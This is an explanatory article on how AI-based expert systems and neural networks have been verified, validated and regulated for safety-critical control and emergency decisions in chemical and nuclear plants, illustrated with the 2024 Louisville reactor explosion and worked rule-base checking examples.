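# Verification and validation of AI for safety-critical control and emergency decisions in industrial plants

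## How plants are controlled and protected, and what verification and validation mean

Verifying and validating artificial intelligence (AI) in industrial plants means showing, with evidence, that a program built by AI methods is fit to help run a chemical works, a refinery or a nuclear power station. Verification checks that a system, or a stage of its design, meets its specification. Validation checks that the finished system does what the plant needs under realistic conditions. Engineers routinely do both for valves and relays. The work became contentious for AI from the late 1980s, when developers offered plants programs that reasoned from written rules and others that were trained on data. Regulators and engineers generally confined both kinds to giving advice, because nobody could show that they were reliable enough to handle an emergency.

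How much evidence a program needs depends on what protections could keep its mistakes from causing an accident. Plants have several layers of protection, including both machines and people, but overheating in a chemical reactor can escalate past all of them in under twenty minutes.

### The layers around an overheating reactor

On 12 November 2024 a reactor exploded at a caramel-colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky. Two workers died when the control room, 40 feet away, collapsed on them. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the afternoon minute by minute in *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026). The reactor held hot sugar syrup. Sugar gives off heat and carbon dioxide as it decomposes, and the heat speeds up the decomposition. If nothing removes the heat fast enough,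 the reaction runs away.

The basic control system, which keeps a plant at normal operating conditions, is the first to respond to such a disturbance. In Louisville, an industrial computer worked a vent valve to hold the pressure at 12 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) and ran steam or cooling water through coils to hold the temperature at 300°F. At 2:39 pm the vent valve closed without a command. The computer signalled it to open a minute later, but it stayed shut. Vapour could no longer escape and carry heat away, so the batch warmed faster than usual. Steam kept flowing to the coils for about eight minutes because the temperature had not reached its set point. By the time the computer shut the steam off, the pressure was about 34 psig. Cooling water came on at 2:48 and slowed the rise only briefly.

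Alarms and operator action come next. The operators had already noticed the readings when the reactor's image on their screen turned red at 2:52. A technician tried to turn the valve with a wrench but could not move it. The factory's written procedure was to pull the fire alarm and evacuate if the reaction was out of control and the pressure was approaching 75 psig. The pressure reached 75 at 2:54, but no alarm marked that limit, key staff did not know it, and they went on troubleshooting until the vessel burst at 2:57. Evacuating at the limit would have given them about three and a half minutes to get out. Regulators allow for such failures. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes in its guidance on control systems that an operator will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. It accepts a rate of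 one in a hundred if exceptional care is taken over alarms, instructions and training.

In many plants, an automatic shutdown would act at this point. A safety system is separate equipment that brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. It has a sensor, a logic unit that compares the reading with the limit, and a valve or switch that carries out the action. Engineers call this action a trip. No such system appears in CSB's narrative of the 18 minutes. For example, a pressure trip set at 20 psig would have cut the steam earlier than the temperature control did. The vessel might still have failed, because CSB's tests showed that the sugar began to decompose at 267°F, within the normal operating range. Some reactions need a more active response, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that stops the reaction, but HSE warns that these measures depend heavily on power,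 water and other utilities.

Relief devices are the last protection for the vessel itself. This reactor had a rupture disc, a thin metal plate that bursts at a set pressure, followed by a spring-loaded relief valve. Both opened at 2:54. The pressure dipped, then climbed to 237 psig, more than three times the vessel's rated pressure. The relief valve's opening was about a quarter of the area needed. The disc would have been enough without the narrower valve behind it.

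The pressure at which a disc bursts matters as well as its size. In an earlier runaway, at a fuel-additive plant in Jacksonville, Florida, where four people died, the disc was set to burst at 400 psig. According to CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), a device of any size would probably have failed to prevent the explosion at that setting, because a second and far more violent reaction had begun by then. The same disc set at 75 psig would probably have prevented the explosion, which came about ten minutes after the operator reported a cooling problem.

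Off-site emergency response deals with hazards that spread beyond the plant. In Louisville the reactor's 2,000-pound shell landed in a residential yard, and officials ordered everyone within a mile to shelter indoors for about an hour and a half.

### Putting numbers on a safety function

A demand is an event in which the safety system has to act. Demands for an emergency shutdown should occur once a year or less, and engineers usually judge the system by its average probability of failing when one occurs. The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs), which the software company itemis tabulates as follows for low-demand functions.

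| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | at worst 1 failure in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | at worst 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | at worst 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | at worst 1 in 10,000 |

Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* derives the required safety integrity level (SIL) by dividing the accident rate the company will tolerate by the rate of demands, meaning how often the shutdown is needed. Suppose a reactor loses cooling once in ten years and the company will accept a burst vessel from that cause once in 2,000 years. The shutdown's probability of failure can then be at most 0.0005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.005, which corresponds to SIL 2.

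As itemis points out, these figures apply only to random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. A mistake in the specification or the software is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore adds requirements on how people develop the system. This distinction matters a great deal for AI because most of what can go wrong with an AI program is built in from the start.

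### Why control and protection are separate

If a controller's failure causes overheating and the same controller is responsible for the shutdown, the shutdown is needed just when the controller cannot perform it. HSE therefore wants protection to be sufficiently independent of control, and where the two share power, wiring or maintenance staff, it wants an explanation of how they stay independent. HSE also limits the reliability that can be claimed for an ordinary control system to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years. US nuclear regulation makes the separation of protection and control a design criterion in its own right, number 24 in the list on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules.

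The failure probabilities of protection layers can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. Suppose an operator fails one time in ten and a trip fails five times in a thousand. If the two are independent, both fail together in one demand out of 2,000. But suppose both rely on the same pressure sensor, which causes two of the trip's five failures in a thousand. When the sensor sticks, the operator and the trip both receive a normal reading, so neither responds. They now fail together about once in 430 demands, although neither fails more often than before.

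A common-cause failure is a single fault or event that disables several supposedly independent protections at once. In *Advanced control systems to improve nuclear power plant reliability and efficiency* (1997), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the version that matters most for software, in which every module of a given type has the same unknown design fault and one triggering event makes them all fail together. A second computer running the same program helps against a burnt-out circuit board but not against a bug. The usual defence is diversity, which means reaching the same end by different means, for instance by tripping on pressure in one system and on temperature in another.

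A gap in knowledge can be a common cause too. The Louisville managers did not know that their sugar could decompose so violently. For that one reason, the cooling was too weak, the relief valve was too small, and the people in the control room could not make sense of what they saw. An AI program built on data from the same plant, or on advice from the same experts, could have the same gap.

### Expert systems and neural networks

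An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from knowledge written down by people, usually as if-then rules. Its knowledge base holds the rules together with facts about the present situation. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, looks for rules whose conditions match the facts, adds their conclusions as new facts, and repeats the search until nothing new follows. A toy version for the Louisville reactor might have three rules:

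1. If the pressure is above its set point and the controller has signalled the vent valve to open, then the vent valve is stuck closed.
2. If the vent valve is stuck closed and the temperature is rising, then the reactor has lost its evaporative cooling.
3. If the reactor has lost its evaporative cooling and the pressure is 75 psig or more, then advise evacuation.

At 2:54 pm the facts were a pressure of 75 psig, a signal to open the valve and a rising temperature. Rule 1 leads to the conclusion that the valve is stuck, rule 2 leads from there to the conclusion that cooling is lost, and rule 3 produces the advice to leave. An engineer can read this reasoning and challenge any step. Rule 1, for example, can be wrong, because a faulty pressure sensor would also satisfy it.

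A neural network has no such rules. It is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training on examples sets in place of a programmer. The smallest possible network, a single unit with two inputs, computes

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)).

Here x₁ could be the pressure above its set point in psi and x₂ the temperature rise in degrees Fahrenheit per minute. The output y lies between 0 and 1, and we can read it as a danger score. With weights w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.5 and an offset b = −4, a reactor that is at its pressure set point and warming by 2 degrees a minute scores about 0.05. A reactor 22 psi over its set point and warming by 5 degrees a minute scores about 0.67.

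Training starts from arbitrary weights. A training program repeatedly runs recorded cases through the network, compares each output with the correct answer, and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Useful networks feed the outputs of many such units into further units and can have millions of weights. An engineer can see what a function with two weights does, but in a network with a million, no single weight corresponds to a statement about the reactor that anyone could dispute.

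### Where AI can enter, and what an error costs there

The mildest use of AI is advising operators. A wrong diagnosis does no harm unless somebody acts on it, or fails to act because of it, and a sceptical operator may catch it. That is less protection in a fast accident, when a plausible wrong explanation can use up the three minutes that people had to leave. A program that only advises can still be part of the safety system. Under HSE's guidance, once a plant counts on an operator's action as part of a safety function, the hardware and software supporting that action need matching integrity. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas, and Specialist Industries* classes an alarm and response as a safety instrumented system (the process industry's name for a safety system built from instruments) if the plant credits them with cutting risk by more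 than a factor of ten.

AI can also adjust normal control, for example by choosing the steam flow. A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from training. Its errors affect the plant directly, but the safety system is still in place, so their main effect is extra demands on that system. In the SIL 2 example above, a learned controller that caused a loss of cooling every year instead of every ten years would raise the expected frequency of a burst vessel from once in 2,000 years to once in 200, with the safety system unchanged. HSE's *About Electrical, Control and Instrumentation (E, C&I)* reports research that attributes releases of hazardous substances to poor control of process conditions, especially during normal operation.

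Deciding a shutdown is different because few layers of protection remain behind the decision. If a trip is missed, only the relief devices and the emergency services are left. A needless trip interrupts production, and operators who see many of them may come to distrust the system or bypass it. In *AI and Functional safety*, a presentation to control engineers, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) expected AI to be used inside a safety function only "in rare cases". AI may also add little, because comparing a pressure with a limit is easy, and HSE observes that valves and other actuators are frequently the least reliable part of a trip. In Louisville, for example, a better decision would not have moved the vent valve.

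The riskiest role for AI is choosing actions during an accident, once the ordinary protections have failed or are failing. A trip has one prearranged safe action, but in an accident there may be several candidates, such as venting, flooding, injecting a chemical or clearing the site, and any of them could be right in one accident and harmful in another. An error can remove the last chance of recovery, and the plant may be in a state that nobody has seen before. Good help would also be most valuable then, because the people in the control room may never have seen such readings either, as happened at Louisville.

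HSE's guidance on control systems reflects this ordering. It says that expert systems are normally used to support operators, and that using them for direct process control is "novel" and needs its own risk assessment.

### Passing verification and failing validation

Both definitions come from conventional software engineering. The IAEA defines verification as checking whether the product of each design phase meets the requirements of the phase before it, so that the code matches the design and the design matches the specification. It defines validation as testing the complete system, hardware and software together, against its functional, performance and interface requirements. Read literally, this definition of validation would let a system pass even if its written requirements left out the decisive case. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Verification and validation of expert systems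 for nuclear power plant applications* sets a stricter standard. It treats verification as internal correctness, which means removing the errors builders make in turning their plan into a design and code, and validation as external correctness, which means the right output in a realistic environment.

The Louisville relief system passes verification but fails validation. It was specified to open at 75 psig. The disc burst as it should have, and CSB found no sign of malfunction in the valve. An identical valve from the neighbouring reactor opened at 77 psig on the test bench, within tolerance. CSB concluded that the system "functioned as designed", but the plant needed a device that could empty the vessel faster than decomposing sugar could fill it. The fault was in the design, which staff had copied from another reactor without any record of the reasoning behind it.

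The same can happen to a program. Suppose the engineers had given the toy expert system a fourth rule: if the relief valve has opened and the pressure is falling, the reactor is under control. A programmer could code this rule correctly, and a check of the rule base would find no contradiction with the other three. Both conditions held briefly at 2:54 pm, so the program would have reported that the reactor was under control with about three minutes left. Only a test that reproduced a runaway reaction, with the relief valve at its true size, would have shown that the rule was wrong.

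Even verification is difficult for a neural network. Verification checks a system against a specification, but as Myklebust and colleagues note, training implements a specification only indirectly, through the data. If the training examples include no runaway reaction, that gap will not show up as a wrong line of code or a missing rule, and the network will still produce a danger score for one.

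## Why expert systems and neural networks were kept out of emergency decisions

In October 1988, specialists from the world's nuclear power industry met at the IAEA in Vienna to work out what expert systems could do for reactor safety. Many were keen to use them. In their report, the IAEA's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), they warned that the industry must not fall behind others in computing, and they wanted expert systems in modernised control rooms. But they ruled out giving a program a role superior to a human's, and they concluded that for the immediate future expert systems should advise operators and not control the plant directly. That conclusion strictly covers only programs that draw on probabilistic safety analysis, the study of how equipment failures and human errors combine into accidents and how often this happens. In practice it fitted nearly all the programs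 discussed at the meeting, since apart from a few rule-based process controllers they only gave advice.

One working group scored thirteen possible uses of AI. Each use earned 0 to 4 points on five kinds of benefit, with risk reduction counting double, and on six aspects of achievability. Diagnosing a reactor's condition after a trip, which would help in an emergency, scored highest for benefit, with 17 points, but joint lowest for achievability, with 8. It scored zero for tolerance of errors. A database of other plants' operating experience came first overall, with 16 for benefit and 17 for achievability. The group admitted that the scores were subjective. It had marked down every use for which validation was critical, because there was a significant chance that AI software would not perform as required.

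### Licensing conditions proposed in Argentina

The report of such a meeting binds no regulator. Grandi, Ferreri and Kunst, of Argentina's National Atomic Energy Commission, gave the regulatory side's view in a paper that the same IAEA report reproduces. They held that any expert system helping to manage an accident needs a licence, and they proposed eleven constraints on it:

1. It recommends the same actions as the plant's approved procedures for abnormal transients (departures from steady operation).
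2. Any private knowledge in it has passed validation and has a licence.
3. Its way of representing knowledge copes with changing scenarios.
4. It works in real time.
5. It takes account of the degree of confidence in each conclusion, and treats a conclusion as certain only if the models behind it have no uncertainty or a known amount.
6. It predicts damage to the reactor core.
7. It has connections to instruments that detect releases of radioactivity.
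8. It contains the licensed safety criteria for sudden energy releases, the integrity of the containment building, and releases to the environment.
9. Where the facts are very uncertain, decisions depend on monitored plant readings, with allowance for measurement errors and failed instruments.
10. After each decision, it receives the relevant new readings.
11. The regulator has access to the plant data inside it, and validation covers how its answers change when those data change.

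The Argentine researchers thought it would be hard to make a program agree with a plant's procedures. Their example was the Embalse nuclear plant, where many different faults share warning signals. Under its written procedure, operators respond to symptoms, stopping the reactor first and looking for the cause later. A program that reasons about causes could reach a different view of the plant than the operators and distract them during a shutdown.

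The same constraint also limits what the program can contribute. An examiner can check a program that always matches the procedure, but such a program adds only speed and consistency. Operators most need fresh reasoning in situations the procedures don't cover, where the examiner has nothing to compare the program's advice with. According to the paper, no known expert system dealt with accidents progressing to core damage.

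They also wanted the operator to keep control of the plant. People have common sense and can handle unforeseen events, and programs had had little success at either. They thought bypassing the operator would be unacceptable to both operators and the public. They allowed one possible exception, for safety systems that must act immediately after the initiating event. Conventional trips, which need no reasoning, already bypass the operator in such cases.

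### The grounds for caution

Emergencies are hard to specify in advance, and without a specification there is nothing to verify a system against. IAEA's *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998) reports the view of specialists who met in July 1996 that specifying a computer solution for extreme faults is "very difficult or impossible", so human flexibility and judgement remain essential. Asking experts does not fully solve this problem, because different experts supply inconsistent knowledge, as the HSE inspector Pearson reported in 1992 in *Emergency Shut Down Systems in Onshore and Offshore Process Operations*. Pearson was also concerned about where to set the boundaries of the operating conditions over which an expert system has control.

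British accident records gave these worries some substance. *Computers in Chemical Plant*, a paper by Jones from about 1991, reported HSE's analysis of incidents involving computerised control. More than 10 per cent stemmed from a poor specification of what the system should do, and more than 30 per cent from poor safety integrity, such as a lack of back-up devices. These were conventional computers, and Jones thought a straightforward step-by-step procedure, starting with a hazard assessment, would have caught many of the faults. Jones asked what anyone should make of expert systems and "neural computers" if companies were not following this procedure for first-generation systems.

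A more technical objection was that an expert system's response time varies. A trip takes the same few steps every time, but an expert system searches, and the length of the search depends on the situation. Suppose a simple inference engine checks all of its 1,000 rules on each scan. A minor fault that leads to one conclusion takes two scans, or 2,000 rule checks, because the second scan has to confirm that nothing more follows. If the conclusions form one long chain and each scan adds only the next link, the engine may need about a million checks. The IAEA participants in 1988 noted that expert systems may respond very slowly to tasks far from their average use, even within their intended scope, and an accident is such a task. They wanted developers to report the best and worst response times as well as the average, and to include the time for collecting data and displaying the result. Eight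 years later, the Manchester specialists found that commercial tools still could not guarantee a response time. They thought this might not matter for a program that only gave advice and could read plant data but not change anything.

A damaged plant also produces bad readings. In the toy rule base for the Louisville reactor, a stuck temperature sensor would have hidden the rise in temperature, so the second rule would never have applied and the program would not have advised evacuation at 75 psig. Participants at the 1988 meeting listed failed sensors among the sensitivities that developers should measure, along with measurement errors, conflicting rules, later extensions of the knowledge base and operator mistakes. Developers could at least test whether the program kept working under each of these, and how much its performance suffered. The participants warned that the causes of a high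 sensitivity were often not evident in a complicated system, and called for more research.

Evidence from real accidents was scarce. Jones explained that engineers could usually draw on records of how often hardware components fail and design back-up accordingly, but that for systematic software faults "little or no meaningful data exists". Pearson described accidents caused by computers in process plants as relatively infrequent. This left few cases from which to write rules, train a network or check either. HSE usually accepted a new system if it was as good as the conventional equipment it replaced. Pearson conceded that this comparison had limits for new concepts, because a powerful digital system has no direct equivalent among relays and its failure may disable a large number of functions.

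Even a developer with plenty of data had no accepted way to test the program. The 1988 participants found no definite solution in the scientific literature for verifying a large knowledge base, because the number of possible situations grows rapidly as rules are added. For the same meeting, Boger of the Israel Atomic Energy Commission collected 276 references on AI in nuclear plants. Very few came from regulatory or safety organisations, which Boger took as a sign that verification and validation by the authorities was one of the main obstacles. According to the IAEA report on the 1996 meeting, nobody had yet fully developed a reliable method for verifying and validating expert systems. At first, the objection applied to all software. Jones listed the validation of software of any kind among HSE's concerns, with "no satisfactory procedures yet".

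The last reason was responsibility. Jones argued that an engineer could in theory follow the logic of a conventional program, but expert systems brought in value judgements and weighted preferences. Jones wanted to know who had interpreted the facts, on what basis the program drew inferences, what standard was used to assign values, and how priorities were set. The Argentine paper gives the example of deliberately venting radioactive gas from a damaged reactor, which can protect the containment building but exposes people outside. It reports that emergency drills showed regulators and utilities may weigh such risks differently. A program that recommends venting has to use somebody's weighting of these risks, and the operator who follows its advice may not know whose weighting it is.

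Remote servicing made it even harder to determine who was responsible. Jones noted that suppliers could now adjust a plant's computer code from another country, where British safety law did not apply.

### Fuzzy controllers and neural networks

Objections to AI in accident decisions did not amount to a ban on AI in control. Fuzzy control, for example, uses if-then rules whose conditions can hold by degrees, so that a pressure can be "fairly high". According to the IAEA's 1997 report on advanced control systems, there was a real chance of verifying and validating such a controller, because an experienced operator can read and judge the rules without deep knowledge of computing. According to the report, about 85 rules were enough to control temperature and steam pressure in a conventional reactor. The surrounding software would need validation only once, after which each new application would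 need only a check of its own rules. A Japanese developer had already built a fuzzy controller for the feedwater of the Fugen reactor.

Neural networks had no readable rules. Their main uses in the same report are checking sensor signals and diagnosing faults, mostly in prototypes. The best-documented example is detecting the sound of loose metal parts striking the inside of a reactor's cooling circuit. Vibrating components and flow noise set off as many as 30 harmless alarms a day. A trained network correctly classified 97 per cent of the recorded patterns and, in a six-week trial at a working plant, all 32 alarm patterns.

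The perfect score is limited evidence of reliability, because a classifier with a 3 per cent error rate would still get 32 patterns in a row right more than a third of the time. That error rate may be tolerable when the network sorts alarms for analysts, as it did in the laboratory. But a network that missed 3 per cent of the demands for a shutdown would fall short of SIL 2.

Licensing gave developers another reason to stay with diagnosis. According to the IAEA publication, expert systems for diagnosing equipment are not important to safety, so plants could introduce them without licensing requirements. This made it easier for companies to sell AI to nuclear plants for maintenance than for protection.

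Neural networks were still restricted to advisory roles in the early 2000s. A 2001 review by Lisboa for HSE covered their industrial use in safety-related applications. In *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks*, Kurd and Kelly describe that review as extensive and attribute the restriction to the lack of any convincing safety argument.

Nabney, Paven and colleagues (1997), in *Practical assessment of neural network applications*, described guidelines that Aston University and Lloyd's Register had developed together and tried on two applications. They found it practical to assess a network as a piece of statistical pattern recognition, but also found that the technology needed more standardisation and its developers needed better habits. The method was workable, but two case studies were not enough to make it accepted.

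### Claims of successful use

Pearson quoted an unnamed supplier's claim that more than 600 expert systems were being used in real-time control of plants around the world. Pearson did not dispute the number, but said the promise of help for operators in an emergency had "yet to be fully realised".

Stanley (1992), in *Expert Systems in the Process Industries*, went further and listed emergency shutdown and recovery from extreme conditions among the "proven successful application areas". Stanley worked for Gensym, which sold a tool for building real-time expert systems. Some systems moved valves or changed controller settings directly. In many others, which Stanley called a grey area, an operator routinely approved each recommendation.

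Stanley also argued for using expert systems in abnormal conditions, because ordinary controllers rely on models of normal operation, which break down in extreme conditions. Simple rules drawn from physics or experience then work better, and an expert system is a convenient place to write them. Expert systems could also diagnose faults quickly. If a stuck valve leaves a distillation column short of returning liquid, the product drifts out of specification after half an hour. An online analyser detects this ten minutes later, and the laboratory confirms it in two hours. Stanley expected a diagnostic program to find the stuck valve in less than a minute.

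These claims deserve some weight because they come from working plants, not only prototypes. But Stanley measured success mostly in money, such as DuPont's returns of up to ten to one and Monsanto's savings of $250,000 a year, and gave no count of emergencies handled or missed, which is needed to judge a safety function. The supplier's figure of 600 has the same weakness, since a system can run for years without facing an emergency. The installations also had different knowledge bases, so success at one plant was weak evidence about the next. If simple rules work best in extreme conditions, a conventional trip may be able to apply them with far less software to check.

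Stanley acknowledged that expert systems adapted from tools for static problems had generally proved too slow, too hard to maintain and often too unreliable for industrial use. Some written in the programming language LISP could pause at seemingly random moments while they reclaimed memory. Stanley argued that specialised real-time tools had removed these faults, but the Manchester specialists did not think they had gone entirely, at least for guaranteed response times.

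Lydiard (1992) offered a more searching defence in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, a survey written at the University of Edinburgh. Lydiard argued that many of the difficulties came from the systems' complexity and the way people developed them, and that the choice of technology mattered less. Developers typically built an expert system by trial and extension, without a clear specification, and often ended up with undocumented code that nobody could validate. Lydiard traced most of the problems specific to these systems to the missing specification. A conventional program written the same way for the same task would be no easier to check. The Vienna participants had similarly complained about the "casual approach" they often saw in development.

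If Lydiard was right, developers could answer part of the objection by writing down requirements, recording where each rule came from and testing in stages. That would still not justify trusting an expert system with an emergency its developers could not specify, because Lydiard also observed that many of these tasks depend on judgements that experts have never made explicit. Often nobody could say which information was relevant. Lydiard thought that testing performance is enough when developers can list all the right answers beforehand, but that otherwise somebody has to examine the reasoning and the input data too. Developers can list the right answers for when to trip a reactor on high pressure, but not for what to do after the trip has failed.

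### Refusals and conditions

Caution in these years varied with the role proposed for the system, and most refusals came with a time limit or a condition.

| Who judged | Role | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1988 meeting | Advice during accidents | Investigate it |
| IAEA, 1988 meeting | Direct control using risk-analysis knowledge | Not in the immediate future |
| IAEA, 1988 meeting | Small rule-based process controllers | Worth further investigation |
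| Grandi, Ferreri and Kunst | Advice during accidents | Yes, with a licence and the eleven constraints |
| Grandi, Ferreri and Kunst | Acting without the operator | No, except perhaps where a safety system must act at once |
| Jones, about 1991 | Safety-related and safety-critical uses | Solve the problems of existing computers first |
| Pearson, 1992 | New control technology, including expert systems | No objection in principle, but assess the effect on safety |
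| IAEA, 1996 meeting | Safety-related roles | Possible with a safety case |
| IAEA, 1996 meeting | Automatic control in safety-related situations | Not currently recommended |
| IAEA, 1996 meeting | Safety systems | A regulator is unlikely to accept it |

The firmest refusals concern programs that act on the plant when safety is at stake. Even there, the Manchester specialists' reason was that expert systems and neural networks were "not yet mature enough" for emergencies and accidents. They expected it to be some time before anyone could make an acceptable case for expert systems in safety-critical applications. They were also predicting what regulators would do, which is weaker evidence than a regulator's decision on an actual application.

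For safety-related roles short of that, they described what a developer would have to show. A regulator would want to know how much the plant relied on the program, whether it was the operator's only source of advice, and what would happen if the operator acted on bad advice. The developer should be able to trace every item in the knowledge base to a design document or a named expert. For a neural network, the developer should record and control its state after training. The plant should log the program's advice so that investigators could later match it to the program's state at the time. Testers could use simulated plant conditions if they also showed that the simulation was correct.

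A developer in 1996 could have met most of these conditions with careful record-keeping, but not the one on validation. The specialists accepted that validation of a knowledge base or a learning system might never be wholly complete, and they settled for "some method" of checking the software's performance.

The judgement on neural networks still held more than two decades later. *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* (Hessami and Sutherland, 2019) reported that proving such networks acceptably safe for safety-critical decisions was still "considered impossible in the current state of the art". One of the main problems it named was showing how a network reaches a given conclusion.

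## Checking the rules of an expert system

Expert systems were easier to check than neural networks because people could read their rules and a computer could search the rules for faults before the program ran. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, compared five tools that performed this search. They argued that the search removes many errors before testing begins but cannot replace testing.

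### Faults in a rule base

| Fault | Example | How a tool finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In the same situation, one rule turns a pump on and another turns it off | Compare rules whose conditions can hold together |
| Redundancy | One rule opens a valve on high pressure, another on high pressure and high temperature | Look for a rule whose conditions include all of another's and lead to the same conclusion |
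| Loop | "If the valve is stuck, cooling is lost" and "if cooling is lost, the valve is stuck" | Follow the chain of rules and see whether it returns to its start |
| Unreachable rule | A rule requires "valve jammed", but every other rule uses "valve stuck" | Look for a condition that no sensor, operator or rule can supply |
| Missing case | There are rules for small and large leaks but none for medium ones | List the possible cases and look for one without a rule |

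Preece and colleagues call these faults anomalies because some are harmless. An engineer may add a redundant rule on purpose, as a shortcut. But redundancy can also mean that somebody left out a condition. In the valve example, perhaps high pressure alone should open the valve only when the tank downstream has room. The shorter rule is then dangerous, and deleting the longer one as redundant would leave the error in place. A tool can flag the pair of rules, but someone who knows the plant has to work out the cause.

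Loops and unreachable rules are easiest to see on a graph. Each rule is a point, and an arrow runs from rule A to rule B if A's conclusion is one of B's conditions. The toy rules for the Louisville reactor form a chain: the stuck valve leads to lost cooling, and lost cooling leads to the advice to evacuate. If someone had typed "jammed" instead of "stuck closed" in the rule about lost cooling, no arrow would reach that rule, and the program would never advise evacuation.

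### Four rules for a cooling pump

Suppose a pump drives cooling water through a valve to a reactor, and an expert system advises operators whether the pump should be on. It has four rules:

1. If the pump is running and the valve is closed, the pump should be off.
2. If the reactor is hot and the pump is running, the pump should be on.
3. If the reactor is hot and the valve is open, the pump should be on.
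4. If the reactor is not hot, the pump should be off.

Each rule is sensible by itself. Rule 1 protects the pump, which would overheat if it ran against a closed valve, and rules 2 and 3 protect the reactor.

To check the rules, an engineer first specifies in the tool that "on" and "off" cannot both be right. The tool cannot infer this from the rules, so experts have to supply all such forbidden combinations. The tool then lists all 8 combinations (2 × 2 × 2) of the three yes-or-no conditions and finds the rules that apply to each.

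| Case | Reactor hot? | Pump running? | Valve open? | Rules that apply | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 2, 3 | on |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 1, 2 | off and on (conflict) |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 3 | on |
| 4 | yes | no | no | none | none (gap) |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | 4 | off |
| 6 | no | yes | no | 1, 4 | off |
| 7 | no | no | yes | 4 | off |
| 8 | no | no | no | 4 | off |

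The conflict in case 2 can lead to the gap in case 4. If the inference engine gives rule 1 priority, the operators switch the pump off. The reactor is then hot with no cooling, and the program gives no advice. One repair is to delete rule 2 and add a rule that opens the valve whenever the reactor is hot and the valve is closed. Rule 3 then turns the pump on in both cases.

Early tools would have caught only some of these problems. The Rule Checker Program, which Stanford University researchers built in 1982, used a table like this one to look for gaps, so it would have found case 4. But it reported a conflict only if one rule's conditions included all of the other's. Rules 1 and 2 share only one condition, so it would have missed case 2.

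KB-Reducer, a later tool from AT&T Bell Laboratories, starts from the plant readings and works forward through the rules, recording the sets of readings that produce each conclusion. Here "off" follows from a running pump with a closed valve, or from a reactor that is not hot. "On" follows from a hot reactor with a running pump, or from a hot reactor with an open valve. The tool then combines each set for "off" with each set for "on" and tests whether the result is possible. Three of the four combinations are impossible because they need a valve that is both open and closed or a reactor that is both hot and not hot. The fourth, a hot reactor with a running pump and a closed valve, is case 2. KB-Reducer can also trace conflicts through long chains of rules, but it does not check for gaps. Checking a knowledge base of 570 rules took ten hours of computing.

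### From eight cases to a million

Each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases, so 20 conditions give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases. A computer can search all of them for conflicts and gaps, but an expert judging whether the system's advice is right in each case would need nearly nine working years at one minute per case.

Real knowledge bases can also have too many combinations of values for a computer to check. Preece and colleagues describe one with 144 rules and 49 parameters, each with three possible values, which gives about 2.4 × 10²³ combinations. Their tool, COVER, had to generate only about 11,000, because it starts with the smallest combinations and combines only parameters that the existing rules already connect. They acknowledge that COVER may therefore overlook a missing rule that depends on two parameters the engineer never thought to connect, and a rare accident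 may well involve such a pair.

The participants in the IAEA's 1988 meeting recommended dividing the knowledge base into parts, testing each part completely while it was still small, and then linking the parts and testing the links, instead of checking everything at the end. If the 20 conditions fall into four independent groups of five, each group has 2⁵ = 32 cases, and the four together have 128. If each group then passes one yes-or-no conclusion, such as "cooling is available", to a final set of rules that chooses the action, the four conclusions can combine in 16 ways, which brings the total to 144 tests. If each conclusion can instead be "normal", "degraded" or "lost", there are 81 combinations and 209 tests in all.

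This saving is valid only if the groups are independent. No group's conclusion may depend on a condition in another group, and the final rules may use only each group's conclusion. A tool can check both requirements from the rule graph. The four pump rules would fail this check if one team took rule 1 as "pump protection" and another took the rest as "reactor cooling". Neither team's rules contain a conflict, but the two sets share conditions and command the same pump, so only testing them together would reveal the conflict.

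Whether the knowledge can be divided this way also depends on the plant. If a group reports only that cooling is lost, the final rules cannot distinguish a failed pump from a stuck valve. This is only a problem if the two faults require different actions, but then the final rules lack information needed for the decision, and none of the 144 tests will reveal this. The Vienna participants therefore wanted developers to study how to divide the knowledge before writing it down.

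Some knowledge bases are hard to divide. In two that belonged to the Concordia group, with about 150 and 500 rules, more than 90 per cent of the rules reached conclusions about the same parameter.

### Consistent rules that are wrong about the plant

The repaired pump rules have no conflict and no gap, but they could still fail at Louisville. A checking tool treats "hot" as a label and does not check whether the temperature behind it is safe. If an engineer defines "hot" as above 300°F, the set point of the Louisville reactor, the table still passes the check, even though the sugar begins to decompose at 267°F. The new rule about opening the valve would also fail if the valve stuck, as the Louisville vent valve did, because the program would keep giving advice that nobody could carry out.

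Finding such errors takes people who know the plant. The Vienna participants wanted the program to display the rules it had used so that an expert could follow its reasoning. But Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, calls inspecting the rules the most common technique and arguably the least reliable. Inspection also cannot reveal a danger that the experts do not know about, as at Louisville.

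Preece describes narrowing the task by separating what a system must never do from how good its answers should be. A minimum requirement might be that the system never advises stopping the last working pump while the reactor is hot. Engineers can check every rule against that requirement even if nobody can state the best action for every accident.

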